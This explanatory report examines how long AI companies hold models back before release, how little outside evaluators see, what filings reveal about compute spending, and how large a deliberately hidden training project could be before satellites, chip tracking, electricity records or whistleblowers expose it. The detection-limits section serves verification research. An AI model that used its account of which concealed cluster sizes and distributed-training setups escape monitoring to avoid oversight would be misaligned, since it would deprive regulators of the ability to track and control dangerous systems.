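There are two figures for o3 and o4-mini because OpenAI and METR gave different lengths for the same work. Outside testing of earlier models sometimes lasted longer. OpenAI started recruiting experts to examine GPT-4 about seven months before its release, but did not say how long each expert had the model. Testers received successive versions of GPT-4o over about two and a half months before its launch.

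Most of these evaluations fell short of European guidance. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for evaluating most serious risks. GPT-5 is the only model in this second table that an evaluator is known to have had access to that early. METR received its first version of the model on 10 July 2025, exactly four weeks before the release, and spent three weeks on the evaluation.

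Evaluators can get access to a model too late to assess it formally. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before its release and a second version two days later. It decided not to give a formal assessment because the experiments it thought necessary would have taken too long to develop.

In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time to test models than before, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). They also had to share limited access with other testers, so they reached their usage caps quickly. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said that evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies because the companies give access voluntarily.

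The list only partly supports the testers' complaint. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from about a week in 2024 to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. AISI's time with Anthropic's models fell from about a week to three working days. The list ends in April 2026, so it would not show a later decline, and it omits every evaluation whose length nobody published.

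Outside testing is also too short to explain most holding times. Even the four weeks of access that testers had to GPT-5 is only about a quarter of the four months Anthropic held back Mythos. Companies do much more testing themselves, often during post-training, so safety work as a whole may account for more of the wait. But if a company says it delayed a model by several months for safety, independent evaluation probably took up only a small part of that time.

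Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that testing should begin during training, because a dangerous model could cause harm inside the company before its release. Earlier testing would also help outsiders establish how long a model was held back. An evaluator who receives a model a week before launch can account for only that week, but access near the end of pre-training would let them account for most of the time.

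### Whether the gap between private and public models is growing

Acharya and Delaney's *The Hidden AI Frontier* claims that AI companies increasingly hold back systems much more capable than anything the public can use. Another view is that the time between training and release has stayed about the same or become shorter. Both can be right, because the difference in ability can grow even if the delay does not.

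Acharya and Delaney's main example, the olympiad model, shows that OpenAI had a system well ahead of its public products in one subject. But a single case from 2025 can't show that the gap has grown, and a comparable gap existed in the autumn of 2022, when OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 while the public had only GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was better than those models at most tasks, whereas OpenAI demonstrated the olympiad model mainly in mathematics.

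The table of holding times shows no sign that delays were growing up to mid-2026. The median fell from 9.5 months for models released by March 2023 to 4 months for the three later ones with usable dates, or to 5.5 months if Claude 3.5 Sonnet is counted from its October version. The comparison leaves out models that companies never released. These may have become more common, but nobody outside the companies can count them.

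A constant delay can still produce a growing gap if models improve faster. The relation is simple:

capability gap = rate of progress × delay

GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 came out eight and a half months apart and differ by about 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or roughly one point a month. At that rate, a company that holds each finished model for four months before release is about 4 points ahead of what the public can use. If progress doubles to two points a month and the company still waits four months, the gap grows to 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. To keep the gap at 4 points, the company would have to cut its delay to two months.

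Progress may well be speeding up by about that much. According to the Straits Times, METR published findings in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If the pace of progress has doubled since 2022 and the typical delay has fallen from 9.5 months to 4, the current delay is equivalent to eight months at the old pace, and the gap has narrowed slightly. If the delay is instead 5.5 months, it is equivalent to eleven, and the gap has widened slightly. The evidence is not enough to tell which case is correct, and METR's finding covers only one company.

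Acharya and Delaney's claim has become more plausible since they made it. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI cancelled one release and kept a mathematics model private, and Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models. If such delays become normal while AI continues to speed up research, both trends will widen the gap between private and public models. But Anthropic also delayed full internal deployment of one model and postponed training the next, which would slow that widening.

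Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day waiting period after it trains a new frontier model. During that time, it will not use the model to make later ones more capable, though it may use it for safety and security research. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a company holds back a model for four months, a 14-day wait leaves about three and a half months in which only its own staff can use the model to make later ones more capable. A 90-day wait would leave about one month.

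## What papers, contracts and filings showed before release

Before a company releases a model, outsiders can learn about it only from what the company and its suppliers have made public. ChatGPT is a good test of how much they can learn this way, because its launch surprised most people even though OpenAI and others had already published nearly all the methods behind it.

### ChatGPT on 29 November 2022

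Before the launch, a careful reader of research papers could have learned how to build such a chatbot. *Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 paper by researchers at Google, described the transformer, the type of neural network behind every GPT model. A transformer processes all the words of a passage at once during training, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper of May 2020 gave the model's size, its mix of training text, the compute it needed and the type of chip.

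OpenAI had also published evidence that bigger training runs would produce better models. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues trained models of many sizes and measured their loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. With a sensible choice of model size and data, loss fell steadily as compute grew:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

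Ten times as much compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11 per cent. The formula doesn't predict what a model with a lower loss can do, so a reader could expect improvement without knowing whether it would be enough for a useful chatbot.

The InstructGPT paper of March 2022 set out the post-training steps that OpenAI later used for ChatGPT. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest version, reinforcement learning took less than 2 per cent of the compute that GPT-3's pre-training had needed. Outsiders could therefore see that turning a language model into an assistant took little compute.

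Google had described its chatbots Meena and LaMDA, and in April 2022 Anthropic published a paper on training a conversational assistant with human feedback. That June, a Google engineer told the Washington Post that he believed LaMDA was sentient, an early sign of how strongly people could react to a fluent chatbot.

Outsiders could also try the technology, because OpenAI had sold access to GPT-3 since 2020. On 28 November 2022 it added text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model trained with human feedback. John Schulman was probably referring to this model when he said that a chat window on top of an existing product would have come fairly close to ChatGPT.

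Less was public about money and hardware. Microsoft had announced its $1 billion investment in 2019 and, in May 2020, a supercomputer for OpenAI with 10,000 graphics chips. If these were V100s running at 35 per cent utilisation, they could have done the computation that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-3.5 in about ten weeks. So the 2020 announcement was enough to show that OpenAI could train such a model. But nobody outside the two companies knew that Microsoft had committed up to $2 billion more in 2021, so the public figure was a third of the true one.

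Outsiders could not have known that the launch was coming, since even OpenAI's board did not. The public also could not have known that GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, although rumours of its development were common. Nobody, including OpenAI, knew how strongly people would respond. Earlier releases gave little reason to expect such a strong response. Meta had opened its BlenderBot 3 chatbot to the American public that August and attracted far less interest.

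Which of these missing facts mattered depends on what someone was trying to predict. Someone could have predicted without any of them that a capable general chatbot would reach the public by the end of 2023. Predicting the release date required knowing about a decision made only about ten days earlier. To predict how capable AI systems would be a year later, the most valuable secret by far was the finished GPT-4, which would have shown the answer directly. The size of the public response mattered most to investors and competitors, but no leak could have revealed it.

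This test overstates what an outsider could have predicted, because hindsight shows which papers to read. Forecasters at the time did worse, though they had access to the same papers on scaling as everyone else. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, by the end of June 2022. Their median prediction was 12.7 per cent, and the actual figure was 50.3 per cent.

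### GPT-4, o1 and DeepSeek

Far more people were watching for GPT-4 than for ChatGPT, and some used it before its release without knowing. From February 2023, Microsoft let people on a waiting list try a new chatbot in its Bing search engine. Microsoft confirmed only on 14 March, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4, that the chatbot ran on an early version of the model.

A widely shared rumour wrongly gave GPT-4 100 trillion parameters, about 55 times the highest of the unofficial estimates that came later. Knowing the true compute would have helped a forecaster, but only up to a point. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used nearly eight times the compute of GPT-3.5, which implies a loss about 10 per cent lower under the published scaling formula. OpenAI reported that GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam and that GPT-4 scored in the top tenth. A forecaster could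 not have predicted that improvement from the formula without the test results themselves, which OpenAI published in March while withholding the model's size, compute and training method.

Before OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, a forecaster could have guessed from public sources that the company was working on reasoning, but not how well its approach would work. Google researchers had shown in 2022 that models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps. OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) described training a model to judge each step of a mathematical solution. Reuters had reported on the Q* project in November 2023 and on a successor called Strawberry in July 2024.

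At the launch, OpenAI published a chart showing that o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think, but it put no numbers on the compute axis. It also hid the model's full reasoning from users and said this was partly for competitive advantage. Selling o1 still revealed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later, so the secrecy protected the method less than OpenAI may have hoped.

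Most of what alarmed investors about DeepSeek's models in January 2025 was already public. The company had published V3's technical report, including the $5.6 million training figure, in late December 2024, and a paper on R1's method on 20 January 2025. Nvidia's shares fell about 17 per cent on 27 January, a month after the V3 report and a week after the R1 paper, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in value. DeepSeek had not disclosed its total stock of chips or what it had spent on experiments.

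Surprise is therefore poor evidence of secrecy, because a launch can cause the same shock whether the company concealed its work or published it in a report that few people read.

### How much developers publish

Readers can track how disclosure has changed by checking whether developers gave four facts about a model when they released or described it.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Amount of training text | Compute or chip-hours | Type of chip |
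|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | No | No | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| o1 (OpenAI) | September 2024 | No | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI stopped publishing these facts between 2020 and 2023, and Google left out the size and compute of Gemini Ultra in December 2023. Developers of open-weight models kept publishing these facts for longer. They have less to gain from hiding a model's size, since anyone who downloads the model can count its parameters.

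*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* comes closest to a systematic count of what companies disclose, scoring each company on 100 yes-or-no questions. Several questions cover what an outsider would need to estimate a model's cost: the compute for the final training run, the compute including experiments, the length of the run, the hardware, and the cost of building the model. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025.

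The average makes both the rise and the fall look larger than they were. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, and much of that year's increase came from facts the companies had not published before. In 2025 the researchers rewrote the questions and scored some companies for the first time, including xAI, which got only 14 points. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* acknowledges that the change in criteria affects the comparison.

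Individual companies' scores give a better idea of what happened. Anthropic lost 5 points and Google 6, small drops that the new questions could account for. OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37, which is harder to attribute to the questions alone. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

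Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still cited the 2025 edition of the transparency index in October 2026, so the index does not yet cover 2026 model reports. Other counts suggest little has improved. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), which summarises Stanford's 2026 AI Index, reports that most notable models are released without their training code. The most common form of release among the models Stanford tracked for 2025 was API access, which gives outsiders the model's answers but not its weights.

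Even open-weight developers generally keep their training data private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data. It also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code, but that project was not competing with OpenAI or Google for customers.

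### Contracts that suppliers disclosed

As developers published less about their methods, their spending became harder to hide, because a company that sells them billions of dollars of computing power may have to disclose the sale to its own shareholders.

On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced a contract with SpaceX to use all the computing capacity of the Colossus 1 data centre, but gave no price or duration. Two weeks later, SpaceX disclosed the price of $1.25 billion a month in its prospectus. In the same passage, quoted in Willison (2026), SpaceX said it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II. Filings rarely include an unreleased model's name, training location and stage of development.

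According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), staff of the American market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), asked SpaceX on 29 May whether it had considered filing the Anthropic agreements themselves. SpaceX answered that the agreements were ordinary business, that either side could end them on 90 days' notice and that it could easily find other users for the chips. None of SpaceX's filings after the final prospectus of 12 June names Anthropic.

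SpaceX's third-quarter report says that an unnamed "Customer B" supplied 34.5 per cent of its $14.6 billion revenue, or about $5.0 billion. On 29 October, Bloomberg reported that Customer B was Anthropic. Anthropic's own accounts support this, showing $5.0 billion of spending on short-term computing in the same quarter. Anthropic's prospectus also shows that the monthly value of its agreements with SpaceX had more than doubled since June, an increase SpaceX had not disclosed. For several months, an outsider could have seen that SpaceX had a very large customer but would have had to infer who it was.

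Data-centre leases can appear much earlier. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that on 6 July the data-centre operator TeraWulf announced a 20-year lease to Anthropic worth $19 billion. TeraWulf expected to open the first part of the 401-megawatt Kentucky site in the second half of 2027 and the rest in 2028. The public learned of the project at least a year before any chip there could train a model.

Other operators do not name their tenants. In Bloomberg Law's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026), Hut 8 describes the tenant of a lease worth at least $9.8 billion only as a "high-investment-grade company". An outsider learns the location, price and length of the lease, but not whether the tenant develops frontier models.

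Larger contracts are not necessarily easier to find in filings. Cape Fear Advisors counted 999 SEC filings that named Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026, before Anthropic had published any of its own. Most came from investment funds listing their holdings. Google and Amazon had the largest known computing deals with Anthropic, but included those deals in much larger totals. CoreWeave, another cloud company, announced its deal in a press release but did not mention Anthropic in its filings. Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of debt for Anthropic's chips and referred only to "a customer" in the filing, though it named Anthropic in a press release about the same financing.

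The size of the Google and Amazon contracts became clear only when Anthropic filed its prospectus in October. CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports commitments of about $114.5 billion to Google and at least $110 billion to Amazon. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) notes that Anthropic still left out the total. Reuters had taken a figure of at least $518 billion from an earlier confidential draft, far below the $895.4 billion that Anthropic later disclosed.

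### How early each trace appears

| Trace | When it appears | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Request for electricity | Sometimes years before a site opens | Often the eventual user, and whether anyone will build the site |
| Data-centre lease | A year or more before the first chips run, for TeraWulf | Sometimes the tenant, and what the chips will do |
| Chip makers' revenue | Weeks to about two quarters before the chips start work | Which developer will use them |
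| Cloud supplier's prospectus | As the capacity comes into use, for SpaceX | What the chips do, and later changes to the contract |
| Developer's prospectus | After years of spending, although it covers future contracts | How much computing goes to each model |

Applications for electricity may be the earliest trace of a project, because new overhead power lines can take years to build. However, data centre developers often apply under the names of little-known subsidiaries, and may ask several utilities for power for a single project. By 2026 there were also so many applications that outsiders could learn little from a single one. In June that year, according to IBTimes UK, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six grid operators it oversees to explain or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users.

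Chip makers' revenue shows how fast the industry is growing but very little about any particular project. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running by then if installation took three months, or 12 million if it took six.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much of this computing power the five best-equipped developers used. Its middle estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 per cent of the 16 million. The remaining chips do other work, such as ranking posts on social networks and running smaller developers' models. The 25,000 chips that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4 equal about 8,000 H100s, or one in every 2,000 H100-equivalents running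 in late 2025, so nobody could find a project of that size in sales figures.

Chip revenue also showed no sign of ChatGPT before its launch. Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold afterward, in 2023, as other companies rushed to respond.

None of these traces shows what the chips are used for. Verdict's *Anthropic secures $45bn SpaceX deal for Claude AI computing power* (2026) says the SpaceX capacity is for running Claude, but Anthropic uses its computers for both research and customers and can shift capacity between the two. OpenAI is unusually open about its total capacity, which it says grew from 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. But Epoch AI needed other reports to work out that OpenAI split its 2025 computing about equally between research and serving customers.

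### How much of a project's spending leaves a trace

Other companies' accounts can show at most what a frontier developer spends on computing, because salaries rarely appear in them. Judging by Anthropic's accounts and Cottier and colleagues' estimates for GPT-4, computing makes up between half and three quarters of a frontier developer's spending.

Much less of it can be linked to the developer. In the third quarter of 2026, the $5.0 billion that SpaceX received from Customer B was 29 per cent of Anthropic's total expenses. In 2025, when Anthropic relied mainly on Amazon and Google, suppliers' filings showed almost none of its expenses. For future contracts, SpaceX, TeraWulf and CoreWeave had named Anthropic as the customer in deals worth about $71 billion by mid-July 2026. That is 14 per cent of the $518 billion in the confidential draft and 8 per cent of the later total.

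Whether a supplier's filings reveal an AI company's spending depends largely on the supplier's size. Companies have to tell shareholders about customers that matter to their business, and Anthropic accounted for a third of SpaceX's revenue. OpenAI's projected bill for computing and data in 2022 was $416 million, about 0.2 per cent of Microsoft's annual revenue. Even if all of it had gone to Microsoft, nobody could have told from the accounts that anyone was building ChatGPT or GPT-4.

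Outsiders can learn little about any one model from a public computing contract. Research takes about half of computing at OpenAI and at most two thirds at Anthropic, and final training runs take 10 to 23 per cent of research compute at the companies for which estimates exist. By these figures, only about 5 to 15 cents of each dollar in a computing contract pays for the final training of released models. Even an outsider who knew the exact price of the SpaceX deal could be wrong by a factor of three about how much of it went into the next Claude.

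## How large a deliberately hidden project could be

Safe Superintelligence keeps its method private, but the industry knows it exists. A developer that wanted to stay unknown would also have to hide its chips, buildings and staff from people looking for them. Researchers have studied how well such a search would work, mainly to help governments enforce possible agreements to limit AI. They usually assume a wealthy state is doing the hiding, so their results are a better guide to what is physically possible than to what a start-up could manage.

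Most of the physical methods are ways of finding hardware, but a developer can train a secret model on computers that are not hidden. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on Microsoft's computers, and finding the building would not have revealed what was running inside. The limits below apply to a developer that hides both the machines and the model.

### What satellites can see

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives the most specific limits, comparing detection methods by the size of the facility. It concludes that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents.

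This limit rests on one test. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer published a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). Since the sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the program's limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the test does not prove that smaller sites are undetectable, and that intelligence agencies may do better than public research.

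Larger data centres are harder to hide because they need more cooling. A 10-megawatt data centre fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment that normally serves much larger buildings. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A 1-megawatt data centre's cooling looks much like that of a hotel or hospital.

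Infrared images show heat directly. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) consider them particularly promising because computing hardware gives off a lot of heat that is difficult to mask. SatVu (2025), which sells such images, published one of a bitcoin-mining data centre in Texas at a resolution of 3.5 metres. But the site is among the largest in the country, so the image is little help in judging how small a data centre the method could find.

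Satellite images are also good for measuring a site once someone has found it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to estimate a site's power from the number and size of its cooling fans. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Finding a site usually depends on company announcements, news reports or permits. A New York Times article, for example, led Epoch AI to Amazon's data centres in Mississippi. Some large buildings are hard to assess from above, including a standard Amazon design that can hold tens of thousands of chips, so even the 10-megawatt limit probably has exceptions.

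Koopmanschap and Barten also report that public research has identified the facilities holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The 15 per cent figure seems to come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. Those sites would hold only 12 per cent of the later total of 20.2 million.

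The figure is out of date. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts coverage at 44 per cent across 86 sites in September 2026, and by 3 December it had reached 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79. The rest is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI started with the largest sites, mostly in the United States, and leaves out most of those that opened before 2024. In November it published an estimate for a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia of about 78,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. Outsiders can therefore estimate the capacity of a site that size in China, at least when its owner is not trying to hide it.

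### Chips without a known owner

Investigators can also start from the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) describes how its researchers divide the manufacturers' total sales among buyers, using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. According to the figures Koopmanschap and Barten take from this work, 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips belong to companies that Epoch AI names, 1.12 million to Chinese buyers as a group, and 3.36 million to others.

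These are probably H100-equivalents, not individual chips, because Google's 5 million H100-equivalents made up about a quarter of the total, which implies about 20 million overall.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, businesses with their own computers, and scientific laboratories under "Other", so the label does not mean that the owners are unknown. CoreWeave, the largest of these cloud companies, has 850 megawatts of data centres. At one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, the ratio behind the 10-megawatt limit, it alone could hold a quarter of the 3.36 million H100-equivalents.

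Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the remaining chips and leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the largest possible hidden cluster. The limit is very loose, because nothing suggests that one owner holds all of these chips. The data are also too imprecise to support a firm number. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), Epoch made a correction in April that removed about 1 million H100-equivalents wrongly counted under "Other", an error about as large as the number of chips expected to stay unaccounted for.

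Customs records could in theory show where chips go. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for a sudden rise in imports that a region's declared data centres cannot explain. They point to an American programme that checks on buyers of military equipment before and after delivery. But official records can miss a lot of smuggling. Researchers estimate that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips reached China in 2024 in breach of American export rules, though Epoch AI stresses that the number is very uncertain. That many chips would be enough for several clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents. Still, outsiders did learn that the trade existed and roughly how large it was.

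### Electricity when training is spread over many sites

A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts day and night. An electricity company would notice a customer that large, but could not tell from the load alone what the power was for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate, probably too low, that there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. Smelters, paper mills and large hospitals also use power around the clock, as do 137 known cryptocurrency mines in the United States. Investigators would also need the electricity company's records, which a hostile government would not hand over.

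Researchers disagree about how useful electricity consumption is as a sign of a hidden project. Wasil and colleagues think that measuring the energy reaching a data centre would show roughly how many FLOP its chips performed, but might catch only large violations. Koopmanschap and Barten see electricity consumption as a check on satellite images, since a building that looks ordinary may still have an unusual electricity bill.

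Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, trust signals from a single site less. They expect advances in distributed training to let many data centres in different places train the same model together, so a site with 5,000 chips could contribute to a large run without standing out. They would rather track chips from the factory onwards, because only a few companies can make them.

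A training run spread over several sites uses at least as much electricity as one at a single site, but even someone with records for every site would need to know which ones belonged together to add up the total. For a GPT-4-sized project, that could make electricity records nearly useless for detecting it. A much larger project would be harder to disperse. Epoch AI's *Data centers* lists the most powerful known site at 1,037 megawatts, and splitting that into 10-megawatt pieces would take about a hundred buildings, each with its own staff, suppliers and deliveries.

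Chip tracking may prove more reliable, but it does not yet exist at the scale Scher and Thiergart envisage, and they say most of the mechanisms they describe need years of research. They also expect large training runs to stay in a few big data centres unless governments ban them. Distributed training is therefore a bigger obstacle to enforcing a future treaty than to tracking what OpenAI or Anthropic builds today.

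### What employees can reveal

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) from the research institute RAND, sets out six largely independent ways to check how a country uses large numbers of AI chips. Three rely on security features in the chips or on devices attached to them, and much of this technology has not been built or thoroughly tested. The other three are available now: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to these six.

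An employee may know what a data centre is training, which no satellite or electricity meter can show. Rewards can encourage people to come forward. Wasil and colleagues cite three whistleblowers who received $83 million after revealing that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. But Baker and colleagues are unsure how well whistleblower programmes work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. OpenAI credited about 280 people for GPT-4, so a project of that size has many more potential whistleblowers than one run by 20.

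### What 10,000 H100-equivalents could train

Suppose a developer hid 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the size at which satellites become reliable, and ran them for nine months at 40 per cent utilisation. An H100 can do about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and nine months is about 2.33 × 10⁷ seconds, so:

10,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 2.33 × 10⁷ ≈ 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The table compares this with a cluster ten times as large and with all the computing power that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The last row is included only for scale, since much of that capacity served customers.

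| H100-equivalents | Power | Compute in nine months | Multiple of GPT-4 | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.6 | 0.18 |
| 100,000 | About 100 megawatts | 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 46 | 1.8 |
| 1.74 million (OpenAI) | 1,900 megawatts | 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP | About 800 | 32 |

The result depends on the assumed utilisation and arithmetic precision. Denain and Wu's 15 to 35 per cent utilisation would lower the smallest cluster's total to between 3.5 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit arithmetic, which would double the table's figure for that cluster to about 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nine times GPT-4's compute and more than a third of Grok 4's.

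A cluster this size could therefore train a chatbot as good as the original GPT-4, with the final run taking about two months. If the developer also had to do its own experiments, and final runs again took 10 to 23 per cent of the total compute, nine months would allow a final run 50 to 100 per cent as large as GPT-4's. Better methods have since reduced the compute needed. DeepSeek trained V3, a stronger model, on 2,048 chips, about a fifth of the number in this example. DeepSeek was not hiding, but a separate building for that cluster would have been far too small for satellites to detect reliably.

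Raising the money would be harder than finding the space. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of a data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt, so 10 megawatts would cost $380 million, close to what OpenAI expected to spend on computing and data in 2022. An investor or a state could pay that, but the chip maker and the builders would know they had a large customer, even if no contract or company filing named that customer.

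A hidden project with 10,000 H100-equivalents could match the leading developers of late 2026 only by using methods that needed far less compute. A training run the size of Grok 4's would occupy all of its chips for about four years in 16-bit arithmetic, or two in 8-bit, leaving none for experiments. By then the leaders would be further ahead, since the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

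Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can entirely rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if its owner is actively concealing it, though they consider 100,000 difficult to hide. A cluster of 100,000 would cost about $3.8 billion. It could complete a run of Grok 4's size in about five months, or in two to four years if it also had to do the experiments. This is the largest hidden project that the published evidence doesn't rule out, and there is no sign that one exists.

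Both ends of this range will shift. The satellite limit depends on power, and chips do more computing per watt with each generation. At the four most powerful American sites on Epoch AI's list, 10 megawatts already supports between 8,000 and 12,000 H100-equivalents. As chips and training methods improve, a cluster too small to detect will be able to train better models, although frontier models will improve too.

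### What the law makes developers disclose

Officials would not have to search for a model if its developer had to report it. Laws in the European Union, California and New York require developers of the largest models to disclose some information about them. These laws differ in how they treat models that a company uses only internally.

| Law | In force | Covers models used only internally | Main reports |
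|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Since August 2025 for general-purpose models | Unsettled | Notice of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Yes | Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use; incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Yes, within New York | Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use; incidents within 72 hours |

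Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the 10²⁵ threshold or learning that a model will pass it, so the duty can arise before training ends. Both GPT-4 and the nine-month run in the example would have passed the threshold.

Pistillo wrote in May 2026 that it is an "open question" whether the act applies to a model that never leaves the company. The act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but it exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a model reaches the market. Kwon and Casper read the first exemption narrowly and think the wording suggests that the act covers internal use. On their reading, a company that used a hidden model to write its commercial software would have a weak claim to the exemption. Even so, the EU's code of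 practice asks for a detailed report on a model only when the developer puts it on the market.

SB 53 explicitly mentions internal use, but only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP have to file summaries about it. The example's run falls just short of that compute threshold in 16-bit arithmetic, and a newcomer with no sales would be exempt however large its model was. Companies send the summaries to the state in confidence, so the public may learn nothing from them. The summaries also leave out the underlying test results, and Kwon and Casper note that the law provides no way to verify them independently.

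New York's law is similar but also requires developers to register, so the state learns which companies to watch but not which models they have. Registration starts in November 2026 and the act itself takes effect on 1 January 2027 (WXXI News, 2026, *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce*; Mondaq, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*), so in December 2026 New York does not yet require reports on internal use. Unlike California's law, the act does not protect whistleblowers.

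These laws are most likely to reveal models that a law-abiding company has not announced, such as the ones Anthropic was holding back in November 2026. A developer determined to stay unknown could fail to report, but it would risk penalties if someone exposed it, and California's law would protect certain employees who did so. Kwon and Casper see the same weakness in a federal bill that senators introduced in September 2025. The bill would let regulators demand a company's code, data and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask.

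## What theory and experts say about long secret projects

A developer that could hide a project for years would still need a good reason to do so. Training one model for years usually wastes computing power, and a company that keeps a finished model to itself gives up sales. But a model that can do AI research may be worth more to the company if it uses the model internally than if it sells access.

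### How long one training run should last

A developer that needs a model by a certain date has to decide when to start training it. Starting early leaves more time to train, while waiting gives access to better chips, better methods and often a larger budget. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) calculates the best time to start.

In the simplest case, the developer buys all its chips at the start and keeps them until the end. The computing power it can buy grows at a steady exponential rate, g, so the total depends on how long the run lasts and when it begins:

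total compute ∝ duration × e^(g × start date)

With a fixed end date, a longer run has to start earlier. Starting slightly earlier raises the training time by a share of 1/duration for each unit of time added. It also means buying slower chips, which lowers the speed of the whole run by a share of g. The gain and the loss cancel when:

best duration = 1 ÷ g

Here g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. If computing power grows fourfold a year, g is about 1.39 and the best duration is 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. If it grows 2.5 times a year, g is about 0.92 and the best duration is 13 months.

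A run that is a few months too long or too short loses little compute, but one that lasts several years loses much of the compute the developer could have had. The table gives each run's compute as a share of the best possible.

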